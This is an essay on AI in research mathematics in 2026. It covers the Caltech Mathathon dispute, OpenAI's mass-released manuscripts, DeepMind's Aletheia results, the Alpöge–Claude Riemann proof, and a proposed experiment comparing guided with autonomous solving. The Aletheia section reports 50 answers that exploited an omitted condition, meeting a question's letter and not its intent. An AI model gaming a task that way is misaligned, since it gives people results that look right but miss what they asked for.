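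The underlying disagreement is about whether people will still understand mathematics if they stop struggling with open problems. If they won't, reserving some problems for people could also benefit the public, as training. The Turkish school experiment described earlier gives some reason to worry about students, but nobody has run a comparable test on research mathematicians. Training is also a weak reason to reserve famous conjectures in particular, since students can learn from solved problems.

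*Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026) argues that mathematics without AI has no future as an academic field, because anyone who cares about the applications of mathematics cannot ignore discoveries made with AI. It adds that chess is thriving even though machines play it better, and predicts that education will remain one of the main jobs of mathematicians. Some mathematicians still prefer to work without AI, and *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Jennifer Chu, 2026) calls them "AI vegans".

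### The Caltech Mathathon

In August 2026, a few students at the California Institute of Technology planned a contest in using AI to solve open problems. They asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting an offer of about $50,000, and Anthropic agreed to the full amount. OpenAI promised to match it. According to *Caltech Mathathon* (2026), the students' original announcement, a hundred teams would have 40 hours to solve conjectures and build new theories. Each team would then defend its results before leading mathematicians, who would assess how well the team understood them. The organisers planned to award some prizes at the event for promising and well-explained results, and more after mathematicians had time to check them.

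The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, drafted by Caltech graduate student Tasmin Chu to oppose the event, argues that mathematicians do much more than prove theorems. They explain their methods at talks, train students and take care not to overtake a colleague who is close to finishing a proof. AI companies, it argues, announce results without doing any of this, and leave mathematicians to check and explain them without pay or credit. The signatories expected the Mathathon to do the same on a larger scale, with 40 hours of fast production followed by weeks or months of checking by other people. Chu's later essay, *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, goes further, arguing that mathematicians have a moral obligation to resist AI companies.

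The original plan partly addressed this objection by requiring teams to show that they understood their results. But a team can understand the main idea of a proof and still miss a false lemma, leaving someone else to find it. The plan also put students in direct competition with researchers who might have spent years on the same conjecture.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Terence Tao and the Caltech professor Sergei Gukov then brought the organisers together with some of the letter's signatories. One signatory, the graduate student Mayla Ward, suggested looking for new proofs of old results. OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship, and Anthropic and the organisers agreed to part ways. A nonprofit led by Tao and the trading firm XTX Markets took over the funding and practical support. In late September, both sides announced the new format in a joint statement. Teams would still have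 40 hours, but some would then spend two months revising and writing up their work with mentors.

The student organiser Brian Zhao has been collecting proofs that are long and hard to understand. One of them, the proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, fills an entire 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*, more than 250 pages. It proves that every finite group with an odd number of elements breaks down into simple commutative pieces. Mathematicians have relied on the theorem for decades, so a new proof would be useful mainly if it were easier to follow. There is no race to prove the theorem first, and a company would gain little publicity from announcing that it is true.

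This format uses AI for what Thurston valued. It does not settle what to do about open problems, where Juhász's argument is strongest. Proofs also still have to be checked, since a new proof of a true theorem can be wrong, but the mentors volunteer to do some of the checking, and a team has two months to find its own mistakes. Interest was high on both sides, and Zhao estimates that about 2,000 mathematicians signed the letter and another 2,000 people applied to take part or to judge.

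The organisers scheduled the new event for mid-November, with two months for revision, so the finished proofs are due in about January 2027. Other mathematicians cannot judge until then whether these proofs are easier to understand than the old ones.

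## Guided work compared with autonomous solving

Lackenby filled a gap his agents had left, but they might have filled it themselves with a few more attempts. Most guided work that succeeds leaves the same doubt about whether the human's help was needed. That doubt has grown since October 2026, when an OpenAI model produced hundreds of results with almost no help. A month later, though, a model working with a mathematician solved the most famous open problem in mathematics.

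### Results from a single prompt

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Other counts differ slightly, presumably because some people count papers and others count problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts 706 results, and Torres cites 377.

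Leading mathematicians cared about some of these problems. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how much space a needle needs to point in every direction. Hong Wang won a Fields Medal in 2026 largely for proving the standard three-dimensional version with Joshua Zahl. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's release included proofs of the conjecture in two other settings, one of them in four dimensions.

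OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Three out of 722 is a low rate, but it covers only the errors somebody noticed within a day. OSVerify, the reviewing system described earlier, later found more errors, though the main conclusions still held. Pagel adds that just under half of the results came with Lean proofs and that few people, if any, fully understand them.

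Google DeepMind has published a more detailed breakdown of results for its research agent Aletheia. The agent writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary prose, and can give up instead of returning a bad one. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran it on 700 questions listed as open in an online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. People then graded everything it returned.

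| Outcome | Problems | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate proof returned | 488 | 69.7% |
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 19.6% |
| Technically correct, but not what Erdős meant to ask | 50 | 7.1% |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 | 1.7% |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 8 | 1.1% |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 | 0.7% |

Of the 200 gradable answers, 68.5% were wrong and 6.5% answered the intended question. The 50 in the third row resemble the two geometry conjectures described earlier, where the question omitted a condition and the model exploited the omission. Feng and colleagues think the problems they settled had stayed open because few people had looked at them, not because they were hard. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", where a model reproduces a proof from its training data without identifying it as existing work.

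Aletheia did much better on First Proof, a set of ten questions that a group of mathematicians released in February 2026. The questions came from their own unpublished research, and they kept their answers encrypted until the deadline. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) reports that the agent solved six, according to a majority of the experts, who disagreed about only one. It offered no solution to the other four. A mathematician reading these answers would have wasted little or no time on wrong proofs, while the Erdős graders read about 15 answers for each useful one. But every First Proof question had a known proof of moderate length, so the agent was never working on something false or hopeless.

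### How Alpöge and Claude found the Riemann proof

Anthropic had already tried the Riemann hypothesis with much less guidance, asking an unreleased research version of Claude to work on it in August 2026. Claude failed to solve it but found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the result as the first major advance by AI on the distribution of prime numbers. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write the result up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Levent Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then worked out what it had done and how it related to earlier work.

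Nearly everything known about how the November proof came about comes from a short statement by Alpöge, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of an argument by Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for *function fields*. These are number systems in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers.

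Stepanov's argument bounds how many points a curve can have. Suppose there are $N$ of them. One builds a function of degree $D$ that is zero at every one of the points, and zero to a high order $m$, which means that its first $m-1$ derivatives vanish there too. Such a function has at most $D$ zeros if each counts as many times as its order, so

$$mN\le D,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad N\le \frac{D}{m}.$$

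If a function of degree $D = 1{,}000$ vanishes to order $m = 10$ at every point, there can be at most 100 points. It takes skill to make $m$ large without making $D$ much larger.

The method depends on derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. Alpöge describes the missing ingredient as "something like differentiating whole numbers". By his account, he steered the two of them toward combining two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" setting, one of which was already new and surprising, and then found the corresponding situation in the real problem. This led them to chains of theta lifts, the operations described earlier that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift standing in for one order of vanishing. Claude suggested using a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand. Alpöge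 counts this among tens of such contributions, and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge supplied the starting ideas and the choice of setting, and Claude supplied much of what followed. It is less clear how long the work took. Torres cites a description of months of repeated, expert-guided work, but the timeline in Alpöge's statement covers a little under six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. The longer period may include his earlier work with Claude on other problems. The first entry in the timeline is OpenAI's announcement of a result on Stepanov determinants, made on the day it released its manuscripts. If that result gave Alpöge one of his ideas, a rival company's model contributed to the best-known success of guided work.

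In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He quotes the computer scientist Christian Szegedy, who thinks Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". I see no reason to doubt that Alpöge's choices affected the route he and Claude took.

But that does not show that there was no route without him. Claude's failure in August is weak evidence for Marcus's view, because the model may have improved by November and OpenAI's result did not exist yet. Predictions about what AI cannot do have also been wrong on this problem. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls that Terence Tao said on an October podcast, five weeks before the proof, that AI could not yet touch the Riemann hypothesis and that he expected people and AI together to make further progress around 2050.

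Alpöge's statement is also informal. It gave the length of the written proof as more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he called that figure a joke, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). The real length is about 60,000 pages. The Lean check does not depend on his statement, but the account of who contributed what depends on his memory and on whether he was being serious. A published log of the conversations would be much better evidence.

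The range of fields in the proof is a small clue to what Claude contributed. Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on the most fields, effectively 12, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields, the highest share of the five. Few people know that many fields well. But Zador, who is not a mathematician, did this sorting automatically, and the results cannot show which of the proof's two authors chose to use each field.

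### Why the two records do not make a fair comparison

The value of OpenAI's 372 problems is hard to compare with that of Alpöge's one because the two projects used different models on different problems, and chose those problems in different ways. OpenAI's model worked through thousands of questions and could succeed wherever it was strong, while Alpöge picked one problem and stayed with it.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing either project used. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, points out that Alpöge works for a company with enormous computing resources and has not disclosed how much he used. If the computing cost millions of dollars, an ordinary number theorist with the same ideas and a normal subscription might have made no progress.

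Unreported failures are the bigger problem. The number of problems OpenAI's model attempted is public, so we know that it made no reported progress on roughly 3,600 of them. There is no such count for guided work. Mathematicians rarely write papers about failed attempts to solve a problem with a model, so the published cases are nearly all successes.

The AI co-mathematician's improvement over its base model on one benchmark did not come from human guidance, but it could easily be mistaken for evidence in favour of guided work because the system was designed for working with people. The research group Epoch AI tested the system on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. *AI co-mathematician* reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, had solved 19%.

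No person helped the co-mathematician solve the problems. Epoch AI's staff only typed them in and collected the answers. For this test, the developers removed the opening conversation, made solving the problem the only goal, and required a final answer within 48 hours. The gain therefore measures how the system organises its agents, what tools they have and how much computing they use. Earlier models took the test with a limit on how much text they could generate, but the co-mathematician had none.

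The developers' own tests suggest how organisation helps. On a tiling problem, the agents turned the question into a large logic puzzle and gave it to a standard solving program, while Gemini on its own looked for a purely theoretical solution, which was far harder. On a representation theory problem, the agents looked up the exact statements of the theorems they needed. Gemini without access to the literature could not match the conditions of its theorems to the problem.

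Extra attempts alone can also make a big difference. Suppose a model has a 19% chance of solving each problem, every attempt is independent, and somebody can recognise a right answer. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is

$$1-0.81^3\approx 47\%.$$

Real problems vary in difficulty, so repeated attempts would gain less than this, and nobody has shown that the co-mathematician's gain came from repeated attempts. But a mathematician who works with a model for a week also gives it many attempts, and these may account for some of the apparent benefit of guidance. One of the system's early users, Semon Rezchikov, noted that other AI systems had failed to prove his lemma when given the same prompt. The developers caution that it is hard to conclude much from this without repeated attempts under controlled conditions.

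### Experiments on people working with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from outside mathematics, published between 2020 and mid-2023. The experiments compared people working with AI, people alone and AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

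Two of the experiments they discuss show how this happens. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The people were better at this task than the AI and could tell when to rely on it. The pooled results followed the same pattern, with gains where people alone did better than the AI and losses where the AI alone did better.

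The systems are now outdated, since most were simple classifiers and none could write a research proof. Most of the tasks involved choosing between fixed options. Only about a tenth of the results came from tasks in which people created something, and the human-AI combinations did relatively better on those. Proving a theorem is more like creating something, while judging whether a finished proof is right is more like choosing between fixed options.

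Later medical studies with chatbots found much the same problem. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, partly because they left out details the models needed.

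These results are a reason to doubt that adding an expert always helps, although a research mathematician has expertise that a member of the public asking about a headache lacks, and can check a suggestion in a way that a doctor with a written case cannot. The evidence from mathematics is inconclusive. The small Lean study described earlier compared people's success with and without AI tools, but didn't test the AI alone on the same proofs.

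### What a person adds when the model is stronger

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tests autonomous solving in a neighbouring subject, theoretical physics. It contains 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong because they differed from the experts' solutions, but closer inspection showed that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

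Suppose an expert checks such a model by redoing each calculation. The model is right 98% of the time and the expert 90% (an invented figure), and their errors are independent. The model is right and the expert wrong in 9.8% of cases, and the reverse is true in 1.8%. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the model about 84% of the time. If the expert always trusted their own answer, accuracy would fall from 98% to 90%. As described earlier, correction does more harm than good here because the model makes so few errors.

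The disagreements are still useful. An expert who rechecks every calculation where the answers differ re-examines only about 12% of the calculations, which include nearly all of the model's mistakes. This works as long as the expert and the model make different mistakes. In *TheoPhysEval*, comparing the answers instead exposed the faults in the human solutions.

The "well-defined" calculations also depended on a good deal of human work. Somebody had to decide which calculations were worth doing and state each one precisely enough to have a single answer. An expert can still do this even if the model is much better at proving things, and so prevent answers like the 50 that missed Erdős's point.

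By his account, Alpöge contributed mainly by choosing where to look, and he corrected few steps, if any. Such a choice takes little effort to try and can save a model from a very long search. A bad choice wastes computing time but doesn't make the final proof any less valid, provided that Lean checks it, so this is much safer than overruling a stronger model's calculation. It may not remain a human speciality, since a model that can run many lines of attack in parallel could also try many settings, and Alpöge credits Claude with several of the later ideas.

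### An experiment that would decide

A fair test would keep the model, problems and budget the same and vary only the human involvement. The problems could come from mathematicians' unpublished work, as in First Proof, so that no answer is available online and every statement has an author who can confirm what it means. The researchers would publish the problem list in advance and report every attempt. Four versions of the test would separate the explanations that are mixed together in the existing cases.

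| Version | What comparing it with the previous one measures |
|---|---|
| Model alone, one prompt | – |
| Model alone, with tools, reviewers and many attempts | Organisation and computing |
| The same, with a person who only asks it to continue or check again | Persistence |
| The same, with an expert who can suggest, correct and redirect | Expertise |

The third version matters because many real messages have no mathematical content, like the 31 requests to "please continue" in the ChatGPT log described earlier. If it did as well as the fourth, mathematicians could have a short program send these messages.

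A comparison of guided and autonomous work has to count the expert's time in the budget. If an expert spends ten hours on a problem at $150 an hour, the model working alone should get another $1,500 of computing. At the prices in *TheoPhysEval*, that would buy at least 500 further attempts at a physics calculation. Research proofs cost more, but the expert's time should be counted in the same way.

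The experiment would need a lot of problems. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the usual estimate for each version is

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

With $p_1=10\%$ and $p_2=20\%$ this gives 196 problems. Ten hours of expert time on each comes to almost 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work shared among the participants. That is expensive for a university department but not for a company that has already run a model on 4,000 problems. The model can start each version with no memory of the others, so every version can use the same problems, which should reduce the number needed.

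Correctness would be easiest to score. Lean could check the proofs whose statements experts had vetted, and referees who did not know which version produced a proof could judge the rest. The referees should also record whether each answer was wrong, already known or not what the author meant, as Feng and colleagues did.

Human time must be compared more carefully, because autonomous solving moves people's work from the start of the process to the end. Suppose checking each answer from the model alone takes $t$ hours and a share $s$ of the answers are good. Each good result then takes $t/s$ hours of human time. If an expert spends $h$ hours guiding and checking each problem and succeeds on a share $g$, each good result takes $h/g$ hours. In the Erdős trial, 13 of 200 answers were good. At that rate, two hours of checking per answer would come to about 31 hours per good result. An expert who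 spent ten hours per problem would have to succeed on about a third of them to match that. A model that declines when it has no proof raises $s$, and a vetted Lean statement cuts $t$, so both make autonomous solving more attractive.

Understanding is the hardest outcome to measure and the easiest to leave out. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, who said of the Riemann hypothesis in November, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". It also quotes a lecture in which Tao argues that mathematicians should value being first to prove something less and digesting proofs more. To assess understanding, the researchers could ask each expert, a few weeks after the trial, to explain the main idea of a proof, adapt it to a related problem and find a gap planted in a copy. A second expert, who had spent the same number of hours reading the proof that the model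 produced alone, would take the same test.

The expert who guided the work might well do better than the reader, having seen which approaches failed and why. But they might do worse if they could no longer keep up with the model near the end and spent their hours approving steps they only partly understood. The reader would have spent all of their time trying to understand the proof.
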